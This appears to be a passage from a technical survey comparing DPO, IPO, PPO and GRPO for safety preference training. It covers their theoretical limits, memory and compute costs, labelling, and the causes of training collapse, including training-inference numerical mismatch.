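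DPO depends more than PPO on how widely the training answers cover what a model could write. Assuming those answers come from the reference model, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the reference model gives reasonable probability to everything any policy might write. For PPO-type training, covering policies close to the reference model is enough. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model. When the pairs came from another model, they first fine-tuned on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

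DPO assumes that the model can represent π*, but even a network with billions of parameters may not be able to, because there are vastly more possible answers than parameters. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward that the model can express, and that "closest" depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of answers. Their example has three answers with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, which could stand for a helpful refusal, a bare refusal and a harmful answer. The policy starts with a third of its probability on each. Raising its only parameter makes the bare refusal more likely and the helpful refusal less likely.

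Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the bare refusal and the harmful answer. DPO raises the parameter because that widens the gap between those two answers. With a beta of 2, the bare refusal rises to 51% and the helpful refusal, the best answer, falls to 19%. The average reward drops from 2 to about 1.88. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, a reference model that covers every answer, and perfect optimisation. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower the parameter, and so would DPO if most comparisons were between the two refusals.

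A one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model, so the example proves only that the failure is possible and doesn't show how common it is. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each training answer to account for what the policy can't express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The improvement over DPO is large, but MMLU-Pro doesn't measure refusals.

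In RLHF, the reward model can also be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO under unlimited data. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't use the reward model's faulty scores. The second case is plausible, since InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion. When both are too limited, either method can do better.

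Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) argue in *Suan*, a paper on safety training, that real runs rarely converge to the minimum of the loss. If so, the gradient during the run matters more than the policy that minimizes the loss, and the derivation describes only that policy.

### Why beta doesn't bound the distance

Beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model in the original objective, and it multiplies the log-ratios in DPO's loss. When labels are mixed, a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model in both cases. For example, if labellers prefer the refusal 88% of the time, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 2, which requires a gap of 2 between the log-ratios when beta is 1 and a gap of 20 when beta is 0.1.

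When every label for a pair favours the same answer, however, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so it has no minimum at a finite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever beta is. Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree, as they always are if only one person labels the pair. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. With unanimous labels, beta affects how fast the weight shrinks, while the learning rate and the length of the run determine how far the policy moves. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

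The loss also takes no account of answers outside the data. Suppose the reference model refuses the dog request 20% of the time, gives the harmful answer 79% of the time and writes unrelated text 1% of the time, and the dataset contains only the first two. Compare two policies:

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Unrelated text | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0 |
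| Policy A | 90% | 2% | 8% | 1.4 |
| Policy B | 9% | 0.2% | 90.8% | 4.0 |

Both policies make the refusal 45 times as likely as the harmful answer, so DPO's loss is the same for both at any beta. PPO would treat them differently, because about nine in ten samples from policy B would be unrelated text, and each would receive a reward model score and a KL deduction. Song and colleagues prove that a policy trained with DPO can diverge from the reference model without limit in this way, whereas PPO-type training can control the divergence because it measures it on the policy's own samples. In practice, a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model may never drift to anything like policy B, but DPO's loss alone doesn't prevent it.

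Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama-3.1 on safety preferences with several values of beta and found that changing beta didn't predictably limit DPO's drift from the reference model. With beta at 0.01, answer quality collapsed so badly that the attack success rate became meaningless.

### Identity preference optimisation

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) deals with the endlessly growing margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way Bradley-Terry turns a preference rate into a reward gap: as the rate approaches 100%, the gap goes to infinity. They use the preference rate itself as the reward, which can't exceed 1. The loss for one pair becomes

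$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ plays the part of beta. With a τ of 0.1 the target gap is 5, exactly the gap in the worked example, where one answer had risen by 2 and the other had fallen by 3. IPO would have no further gradient on that pair, and would pull the two answers back together if the gap grew to 6. DPO would still be widening it, with a weight of 0.378.

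When two answers start out equally likely and one always wins, DPO's best policy gives the winner a probability of 100% at any beta. IPO's gives it 62% with a τ of 1 and 99.3% with a τ of 0.1, so τ still affects the result. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on problems with three or four possible answers, not on language models.

A fixed gap has its own drawback, because it is measured from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the worse answer strongly enough, IPO can reach a loss of zero with the pair still in the wrong order. A gap of 5 multiplies the reference model's odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 148. If the harmful answer were 1,000 times as likely as the refusal under the reference model, it would still be nearly seven times as likely under a perfectly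 trained IPO policy. Like DPO's loss, IPO's doesn't depend on answers outside the data, so it would be the same for policies A and B. Song and colleagues' result on unlimited divergence also applies to IPO.

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared the methods on safety data across eight families of open models. IPO largely avoided over-refusal and kept answers helpful, but it made the models only slightly safer. DPO and its safety-specific variant SafeDPO cut attack success much further but caused more over-refusal and worse answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa used each method's published default settings, so a smaller τ, which widens the target gap, might have made IPO's models safer.

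## What each method costs in memory, computing time and labour

DPO has a reputation for needing fewer resources than PPO, mainly because it keeps fewer models in memory and doesn't generate answers during training. It saves less on the work of labelling comparisons and of tuning and repairing runs. Its advantage in computing time also shrinks when developers repeat it on newly generated answers.

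### Memory

Training a parameter takes much more memory than storing it. In the usual mixed-precision setup, each trained parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy that accumulates small changes, and 8 for two running averages that Adam, the standard optimiser, maintains. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 128 GB when training and 16 GB when frozen.

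| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 128 GB |

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the reference model can process the whole dataset once before training while the software saves one log-probability per answer. PPO and GRPO can't do this because the policy generates their answers during training.

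Most of PPO's extra memory goes to the value model. GRPO, which has no value model, needs only 16 GB more than DPO. If a program scores the answers and the developer omits the KL penalty, as in many recent reasoning runs, GRPO needs 128 GB, less than ordinary DPO. But scoring refusals requires a judge model, which takes up memory wherever it runs.

The value model can also be much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT used a 175-billion-parameter policy with 6-billion-parameter value and reward models. By the same rule, the policy and its reference model would take 3,150 GB and the value and reward models together 108 GB, so PPO would need about 3% more memory than DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, using value and reward models of 1 billion parameters each would cut PPO's total from 288 GB to 162 GB.

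Adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters added to a frozen model, reduce memory use further. With an adapter of 80 million parameters, 1% of the model's size, DPO needs about 17 GB. DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model, because switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference model. PPO needs about 35 GB if the value model is a second adapter on the same frozen model and the reward model is separate. The gap between the two methods falls from 144 GB to about 17 GB.

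These sums leave out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps to compute gradients. Activations grow with the batch size and the length of the answers. PPO and GRPO also need memory for generating text, because the model keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the tokens so far. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, or roughly 8 GB for 64 answers of 1,000 tokens.

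Generation software usually holds its own copy of the policy, and large runs use many copies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes using 20 generation servers, each with a full copy, for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, those copies take 1,280 GB in total, while the policy in training takes 512 GB by the rule of 16 bytes per parameter.

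### Why generating answers takes most of the time

When a model trains on a finished answer, it processes all the tokens in parallel because they are already known. When it generates an answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so 1,000 tokens take 1,000 sequential passes through the network. Each pass reads all the model's weights from the GPU's memory but does little arithmetic with them. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies repeatedly reading the weights and the cache as the main limit on generation speed.

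The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB, and Nvidia's H100, a GPU common in this research, reads about 3.35 TB per second. Generating each token requires reading all the weights, which takes at least 5 milliseconds, so a 1,000-token answer takes at least 5 seconds. Training on the finished answer would need only about a tenth of a second of an H100's computing time. Generating many answers at once lets them share each read of the weights, but still leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Even after a series of improvements, generation used only 1% of that capacity in a benchmark by Ettinger and colleagues, compared with more than 40% in pretraining.

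*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by formally counting operations. GRPO avoids the value model's computation but keeps PPO's main bottleneck, token-by-token generation. DPO has no generation step, so its computing profile is close to SFT's.

In measurements from 2026, generation took between about half and three-quarters of each training step:

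- *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO, using prompt and answer lengths from real user traffic. Generation took 49% of the time, and 58% when the answers were lengthened to imitate extended reasoning.
- *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured an average of 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.
- *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found 65% to 72% in two setups for training reasoning models.
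- *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) found 66% to 73% on mathematics and 56% on an office-assistant task that included using tools.

Most of these runs trained models to reason at length. Refusals are much shorter, so generation may take a smaller share of the computing time in safety training, but it can still take the largest share. In *Safety Mid-Training*, 5,000 steps of GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 10 to 13 hours on a four-GPU workstation. SFT of a model more than twice that size took about an hour and a half on the same kind of workstation.

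Scoring the answers adds to the training time. In *SetGRPO* (2026), an ordinary GRPO step took 82 seconds; generating the answers took 48 seconds and scoring them took 18. Safety training takes similar extra time whenever another model judges whether an answer is harmful.

A few slow answers can delay a whole batch. When *EfficientRollout* timed a batch from Llama-3.1-8B, half the answers finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. If the update can't start until every answer is finished, three-quarters of the generation time is spent on the last 1%.

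The number of answers sampled per prompt often affects training time more than the size of the model does. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO on 64 H100s took 61 hours for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 9 billion. Doubling the number of answers nearly doubled the time for the smallest model, from 61 to 119 hours. Training is therefore slow on prompts that the policy nearly always refuses, because GRPO needs large groups of answers to find the rare harmful one.

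### Speeding up generation

With continuous batching, the software starts a new answer as soon as another finishes, instead of waiting for the whole batch. Ettinger and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, but the average was 14,628. They calculate that waiting for each batch to finish would have wasted up to 54% of the computation.

Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to predict the next few tokens, and the policy checks all the predictions in a single pass. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* reports that this made generation 1.54 and 1.77 times as fast in two setups. The whole training step became only 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast, because the other stages took as long as before. The policy's accuracy on competition mathematics changed almost identically during training with and without the draft model.

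The policy changes during training, so a fixed draft model may predict its output less and less accurately. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* therefore trains the draft model alongside the policy. This made updates take 6% to 20% longer but saved much more time on generation. The whole process ran 1.13 to 2.02 times as fast on mathematics and 1.26 to 1.41 times as fast on the office-assistant task.

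Asynchronous training can save more. Some GPUs keep generating answers while others update the policy, so neither group waits for the other to finish a batch. *MOLT* (2026) tested both approaches on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 16 GPUs. Running 12,000 updates took 69 hours with asynchronous training and 165 hours with synchronous training. After 6,000 updates, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was almost the same, at 48.8% and 48.9%. However, asynchronous training uses answers from a slightly older version of the policy, and *GAC* (2026) found asynchronous runs much more prone to collapse.

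Ettinger and colleagues also loaded new weights into the generating copies mid-answer, so a single answer could come from several versions of the policy. In their benchmark, this raised the speed from 1,358 to 2,949 tokens per second, compared with 881 before any of their improvements. The newer system cut a training run for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from about 15 days to 6, with similar results.

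### PPO and DPO on the same safety data

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, timed both kinds of training on one safety dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 74,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. All the times are for eight H100s:

| Training | Hours | GPU-hours |
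|---|---|---|
| One model with a DPO-type loss | 1 | 8 |
| Four DPO models, later combined | 4 | 32 |
| Safe-RLHF: one PPO model with separate scores for helpfulness and harm | 19 | 152 |
| Reward Soup: two PPO models, later averaged | 31 | 248 |

Safe-RLHF does more work than plain PPO because two models score every answer. Reward Soup is a better guide to plain PPO's computing time, since each of its two policies has a single reward model. One of its PPO runs took about 15.5 hours, roughly 15 times as long as a DPO run. Both methods had a maximum length of 512 tokens, so long reasoning can't explain the gap. The DPO runs were shorter even though they went through the data twice and the PPO runs only once.

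The exact ratio is uncertain because Liang and colleagues don't state whether the PPO times include training the reward models. Their appendix also describes the four hours for the DPO models as GPU-hours, which would reduce DPO's computing time by a further factor of eight. The resulting models behaved differently, so the table doesn't show how much computing time each method needs to produce an equally safe model.

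Other measurements of DPO fall in the same range. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO on Llama-3-8B took 4 hours and 20 minutes on four A100s, an older type of GPU, or about 17 GPU-hours. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, took 27% less time. That is close to the expected saving, because a training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, so the reference model's forward pass accounts for about a quarter of DPO's computation. Storing the reference probabilities should save nearly as much when a developer trains on the same data many times.

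### What Olmo 3 cost

Ettinger and colleagues give a detailed account of the costs of a full training pipeline. For their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stages up to and including reinforcement learning (RL) took the following time on H100s, not counting pretraining:

| Stage | Time | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, four learning rates | 36 hours | 256 per run | 36,864 |
| DPO, learning-rate sweep | About 18 hours | 64 per run | At most 1,152 per run |
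| First RL runs | About 5 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Extended RL run | 21 days | 224 | 112,896 |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the extended RL run cost about $226,000 and a single DPO run at most $2,300. Most of the RL cost was for generating answers, which used 20 of the 28 servers. The other eight updated the policy but were idle 75% of the time, waiting for those answers.

The ratio of about 100 to 1 doesn't show how PPO compares with DPO for safety training, because the RL stage used a GRPO-type method and aimed mainly at reasoning. Its answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, while a refusal may need only 100. Ettinger and colleagues also chose to extend the RL stage. They had already released a model after the first RL runs and continued their best run to improve it.

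A short RL stage can take much less computing time than SFT. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) recorded 763 GPU-hours for a 40-step GRPO run and about 17,205 for SFT. Both figures cover only the training that led to the released model, excluding tests, retries and discarded runs.

For the largest InstructGPT model in 2022, PPO took about 12 times as much computation as SFT but less than 2% as much as pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported 60 petaflop/s-days for PPO, 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pretraining. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day. For Olmo 3, the extended RL run alone took about 12% as many GPU-hours as the initial pretraining. RL's share is larger in GPU-hours, which are what developers pay for, than in operations, because GPUs do so little arithmetic while generating text.

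### Labels and checking them

DPO needs as many labels to start as PPO does, because PPO's reward model learns from the same kind of preference pairs. PPO may need fewer labels later, because it can also train on unlabelled prompts.

Open datasets cost nothing to download, but their labels need checking. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to score five open DPO datasets. In four of them, the model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. Reward models make mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't prove the label is wrong.

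Djuhera and colleagues combined the reward scores with another model's ratings of the prompts to select pairs from all five datasets. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the best of the five, and training on it led to better results on important benchmarks. Training on less data also takes less computation, which can offset some of the computation used to check the data. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they don't show whether the same filter would improve refusals.

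Published training times can leave out the work of preparing data. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), DPO on safety data took only 1.35 GPU-hours per epoch for one model and 1.55 for another, not counting the preparation of the responses.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

DPO uses fewer resources than PPO in large part because it trains on a fixed set of answers. As the policy changes, those answers resemble its own less and less, so many developers run DPO in rounds. In each round, the policy generates new answers, people or a model compare them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. Each round therefore adds the work of generating and comparing answers.

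Iterative DPO requires new preference labelling in each round, as *PILAF* (2025) describes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) used 20,000 prompts per round. With two answers per prompt, three rounds of that size would require 120,000 generated answers and 60,000 comparisons. The paper separately reports the resources used for sampling, feedback and training, because methods with the same number of prompts and rounds can differ in all three.

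Online DPO generates new pairs at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the policy generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. With 8-billion-parameter models, this takes 160 GB, the same as GRPO, plus memory for generation. Compared with PPO, it saves only the value model.

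Developers can also choose a method between offline and online training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes semi-online DPO, in which the model that generates the answers receives the policy's new weights only once every several updates. Less frequent syncing doesn't reduce the number of answers, but it lets the software generate them in larger batches.

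*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this is why a few offline rounds, usually fewer than ten, take much less computing time than fully online training. In the batch from Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the slowest 1% of answers added 93 seconds. If every batch had the same delay, it would add about 23 hours over 900 updates, a typical number for a PPO run, but less than five minutes over three rounds of iterative DPO.

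### Tuning, evaluation and repairs

A single DPO run takes little computing time, but developers rarely know the right settings in advance. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) found in *GAW-PO* that standard DPO's performance fell sharply as they lowered beta. Trying four learning rates with each of three beta values would take 12 runs. Liang and colleagues measured 8 GPU-hours per run, so 12 runs would take 96 GPU-hours, not far below the 124 for one of their PPO models.

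PPO also needs tuning. Liang and colleagues list 23 settings for it, about twice as many as for DPO, and the reward models have their own. Many are routine, but the value model's learning rate, the KL penalty and the clipping range can all affect the result. Twelve PPO runs would take about 1,500 GPU-hours.

The time and computation each run takes limit how much developers experiment. Ettinger and colleagues found RL experiments too long and expensive to test every combination of data and methods. They tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics, chose a mix of training data for the 7-billion-parameter model, and used the same mix for the larger one. These demands also complicate comparisons of PPO and DPO. PPO uses far more computation for the same number of runs, so giving both methods equal computation allows far more tuning of DPO.

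Every candidate model then needs evaluation, which requires generating text even if training did not. For Olmo 3, 36 hours of SFT runs were followed by about 12 hours of evaluating models, merging them and confirming the final choice. A safety team has to generate and judge each candidate's answers to both harmful and harmless requests, so evaluation can take up a large part of the budget for a DPO sweep.

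PPO-type training also takes more engineering work, because the systems for generating, scoring and training have to run together. Ettinger and colleagues put significant engineering effort into generation but could reuse the training code from their previous model. They estimated that training would become the bottleneck only if generation were more than eight times as fast.

Technical faults can delay either method. The first RL runs for Olmo 3 lost at least one of their five days to stability problems. The DPO sweep needed only about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

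## Why PPO-type training runs collapse or vary

In a training collapse, a policy that had learned to refuse the request about the neighbour's dog might start writing repetitive or broken text. Its average score would fall, whereas the score of a policy that exploits a bad reward keeps rising. Runs can also vary without collapsing, when a new random seed or set of prompts leads to a noticeably different model.

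PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE share most causes of collapse, because all three learn from answers that the policy samples. Researchers have measured these causes mainly on mathematics and coding tasks, so the results show how this kind of training can fail, but not how often safety training fails.

### Poor value estimates

PPO runs commonly start the value model as a copy of the reward model. This can bias the advantage estimates because the reward model was trained to score finished answers, while the value model must predict the final score from an unfinished one.

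*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces one kind of collapse to this difference. In PPO runs on long reasoning, the copied value model made errors that favoured earlier tokens over later ones. As a result, the policy wrote shorter answers, until it no longer reasoned at length before answering.

The remedy is to train the value model before PPO starts. The developer keeps the policy fixed, samples answers from it and trains the value model on their final scores until its predictions are accurate. *VAPO* (2025) adopts this step and also uses different lambdas for the value model and the policy. A lambda of 0.95 shrinks the effect of a change in the prediction 100 tokens later to 0.6% of its size, so the final score hardly affects what the value model learns about early tokens. A lambda of 1 passes the final score back to early tokens in full.

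This problem should be milder for short refusals, since a change 20 tokens later still counts for 36% of its full weight. GRPO avoids the problem altogether because it has no value model.

### Small and noisy batches

Each update relies on a sample of the policy's answers, and a small sample can be misleading. Suppose the policy is writing programs and 2% of them pass their tests. A batch of 64 then contains 1.3 correct programs on average, and 27% of batches contain none. A batch of 512 contains about ten on average and almost always has at least one.

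Xu and colleagues measured how much such details matter. They trained CodeLlama-34B on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, with a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. They also trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Starting from a baseline with batches of 64, they added three changes one after another. The coding columns give the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved, and the last column gives the average score from a separate reward model:

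| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| With a slowly updated reference model as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation, so a batch with unusually large rewards has no more influence than any other. The slowly updated reference model, a running average of the policy's recent weights, lets the policy move further from the SFT model, which Xu and colleagues consider useful on hard tasks. In safety training, it would also make the penalty less effective at preserving whatever good behaviour the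 SFT model had.

Baseline PPO more than halved the model's success on introductory problems, but PPO beat the SFT model once the settings changed, so the loss came from the settings rather than from PPO itself. PPO still needs careful tuning, since it can do this much damage with a batch size of 64. Results on one task may not reveal the danger on another, since the baseline came within 0.012 of the best score on dialogue. Because Xu and colleagues added the changes in a fixed order, we can't tell from the table what larger batches would have achieved without normalisation.

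The dialogue task was sensitive to a different setting, the KL penalty coefficient beta. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the score from 0.718 to 0.629, while removing the penalty lowered it only to 0.705. On APPS, with a 13-billion-parameter model, the same range of beta values changed the average success rate by about two percentage points.

Larger batches average out random errors in the reward but not systematic ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, tried a reward from a judge that decided whether each prediction could be a real response. Training barely progressed, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions. A safety judge that often marked proper refusals as failures could slow training in the same way.

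### Stale answers

PPO uses a probability ratio to correct for changes in the policy since it generated a batch, and this correction gets harder as the batch ages. Suppose the policy refused the dog request 60% of the time when it generated a batch and now refuses 95% of the time. Then 40% of the answers in the batch are harmful, compared with 5% of the answers the current policy would give. Clipping removes the gradient from many of the harmful tokens, which leaves less of the batch to learn from.

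Asynchronous training makes answers stale by design, and the evidence on the danger is mixed. *GAC* reports collapses, while *MOLT* reports nearly unchanged accuracy. How many updates the generating copy lags behind probably matters more than whether training is asynchronous.

### Loss of variety

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

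Reinforcement learning normally lowers a policy's entropy because it concentrates probability on answers that score well. With two possible answers, for example, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. In an entropy collapse, the policy settles on a few answers too early and stops finding better ones.

The process reinforces itself. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 6% of groups of 64, so it can seldom receive a positive advantage, while common answers keep receiving updates. With GRPO, near-identical answers also lead to more unanimous groups.

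Training samples can be too similar even before the policy loses variety. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training collapsed quickly after long interactions were each split into several samples that shared most of their opening text. The paper links this to the "Echo Trap", in which rewards stop varying and the policy degenerates during multi-turn agent training.

For the dog request, low entropy is partly the aim, since the policy should refuse every time. But the policy may settle on one stock refusal and start using it for harmless questions too. The usual countermeasures are a higher upper clipping limit, as in DAPO, and smaller updates. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering the learning rate during a run helped preserve entropy.

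### When the two programs disagree

Large training systems use one program to generate answers and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they can give the same token different probabilities because they add numbers in different orders and round after each step. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

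The resulting training-inference mismatch is usually tiny. However, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found tokens whose log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, so one program assigned them about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. In one sentence about a competition problem, the two programs assigned the highest probability to different tokens.

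To isolate the effect, the researchers built VeXact, a generation program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. It uses the same model code and always adds numbers in the same order, at some cost in speed. They compared it with vLLM, a widely used generation program, and trained with REINFORCE, making one update per batch and using no clipping that could hide the effect. The larger model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on mathematics with answers of up to 20,480 tokens and tested on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school pupils:

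| Measure | vLLM before the decline | vLLM after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| AIME 2024 reward | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. A smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact. Since only the generation program differed, the mismatch must have caused the decline, at least with these settings.

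### Why clipping and KL monitoring missed the onset

The same researchers then trained the smaller model with GRPO, which does use clipping. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM the outcome depended on the source of π_old, the probability under the sampling policy that forms the denominator of the ratio.

In one setup, the training program recomputed π_old. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. In the other, which used the probabilities vLLM had recorded during generation, the reward fell to about 0.4 but not to zero. VeXact also remained more stable with two other random seeds, another mathematics dataset and a small Llama model.

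An example with one token shows why clipping didn't help. Suppose vLLM generated the token with a probability of 0.20, but the training program computes a probability of 0.54. If the training program recomputes π_old, the ratio before the first update is 0.54/0.54, or 1. Clipping then has no effect, although vLLM samples the token far less often than the training program's probability implies. If the software uses vLLM's probability as π_old instead, the ratio is 0.54/0.20, or 2.7. Clipping then removes the gradient if the advantage is positive, as if the policy had already moved too far.

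KL monitoring failed for the same reason in the first setup. The monitored KL was the divergence between the updated policy and the sampling policy, which is separate from the penalty for leaving the reference model. It was calculated from the same ratio, with both probabilities taken from the training program, so it stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. One of the two estimators could also hide changes because positive and negative values cancelled in the average. Meanwhile, the mismatch was distorting the updates, most strongly for tokens with negative advantages.

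With vLLM's recorded probabilities, the KL estimates rose, but training still went wrong. The gradient improves the policy as the training program computes it, but the answers come from vLLM's version. In the first ten steps of a test on simple math problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

Developers can detect numerical mismatch more directly by comparing the two programs' probabilities for the same sampled tokens. Clipping can help with stale answers, but it doesn't replace this check. According to the VeXact paper, Marek and Ryabinin found that corrections that work against stale answers fail against numerical mismatch.

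### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch grows as training goes wrong, rather than being a fixed numerical error. When they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. When they cut the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed small and training remained stable, but the model learned more slowly.

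Part of their explanation is a standard result about noisy gradients. If the gradient estimate is right on average, the expected improvement from one update satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_{k+1})\big] - J(\theta_k) \;\ge\; \eta\left(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla J\|^2 \;-\; \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}$$

Here J is the expected reward, η the learning rate, L a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, and Var the noise in the gradient estimate. For small η, dividing the learning rate by ten cuts the guaranteed progress about tenfold but the noise term a hundredfold. This doesn't fully cover mismatch, which also biases the gradient. In the full formula, the main bias term shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, as progress does, so lowering the learning rate doesn't reduce that term relative to progress.

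Starting with a low learning rate wastes time, so Zhang and colleagues lower it only when trouble seems likely. Their warning sign is a sudden rise in answer length, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove that the worst-case gradient error from mismatch grows with the square of the length. Their schedule halves the learning rate at intervals of about 1.8 times the number of steps before the length rose, until the rate reaches a tenth of its starting value.

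For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rise came near step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, while halving every 250 steps only delayed it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 comes from two closely related models and may not apply to others.

The two explanations are compatible. VeXact prevented the decline by removing the mismatch, so the mismatch helped cause it. Zhang and colleagues prevented collapse with smaller updates while leaving the mismatch in place, so the mismatch alone was not enough to cause collapse. Most likely, numerical errors distort the updates, and large updates move the policy to regions where those errors grow.

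### Correcting the mismatch without causing a collapse

Another remedy leaves both programs unchanged and weights each token by p/q, where p is the probability the training program gives that token and q is the probability the generation program gives it. On average, this cancels the mismatch for each token, given the text before it. But a few tokens can get very large weights, so developers usually cap the weights or discard the answers with the largest mismatch.

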